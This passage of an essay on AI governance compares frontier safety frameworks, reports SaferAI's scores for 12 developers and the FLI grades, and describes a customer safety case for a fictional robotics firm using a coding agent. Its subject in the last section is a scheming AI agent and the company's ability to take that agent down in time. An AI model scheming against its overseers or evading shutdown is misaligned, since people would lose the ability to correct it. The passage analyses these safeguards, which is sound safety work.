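A four-month delay is better evidence for an organisational claim than a clause in either framework. But Amodei chose the examples himself, so a reviewer would also want to see the cases where staff proposed a delay and the company rejected it.

The comparison suggests that a law can make a developer address a subject without determining what the developer commits to do about it. OpenAI's firmest commitment about unreleased models is in its voluntary document. The company wrote that commitment before California passed its law, so it can't have put it in the voluntary document to escape the law, but it also had no duty to carry all of it over into the document the law requires.

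### How much the frameworks commit developers to

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives each company a score on each criterion, with the relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

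Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

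Between them, the 12 developers had already written down most of what the scheme asks for on governance, a larger share than in any other area. But no single developer had adopted all of it, and the typical one had adopted so little that governance also had the widest gap between combined and typical practice. Seven developers scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some of the analysis of AI risk still has to be invented. If they are right, developers can't easily blame weak organisational commitments on a lack of methods.

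The scores record only whether a written commitment was present, not how good it was. A high governance score therefore rules out the "absent" grade of omission, but the evidence may still be token. The commitments were often loose: many developers said only that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and left unclear who had the final say. Anyone building a safety case on such a framework would have to supply the missing assumptions, including who decides and what would lead them to stop.

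In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute also gave Anthropic the best overall grade, and ranked it first in five of six areas. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Most of the detailed evidence about lapses in 2026 comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it doesn't show that their conduct is worse than that of companies that publish less.

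Google DeepMind is harder to classify. Google took part with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside the four developers. Google DeepMind has also published a safety case on scheming, which mattered to people outside the company.

### Safety cases for customers

A company that builds a product on a frontier model has to argue for the model's safety, even though it did not make the model and has no safety case for it from the developer. Barrett and colleagues reported this gap in August 2026 and tried to write such an argument.

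They invented RobotCorp, a robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write its product code. Its robots work alongside people. They chose scheming as the danger partly because they could use Google DeepMind's case as a component. Without it, they would have had to start with a model they knew little about.

The case they wrote for RobotCorp includes a claim about taking the agent down if something goes wrong. They raise three challenges to its timing: the delay between detecting a problem and responding, the agent's growing capabilities in the meantime, and code already in the company's shipped products. They also discuss human insiders. These topics are close to the organisational and security premises that the 2024 and 2025 sketches treated lightly, and no regulator had asked for them.

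This is only one case, and the team included Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on safety cases in other industries for much longer than AI researchers have. But the customer's position probably also helped. RobotCorp would be responsible for an injury on the factory floor, so its managers would want to know how quickly the model's developer responds to a warning and whether it would tell them. A large enough customer could make satisfactory answers a condition of its contract.
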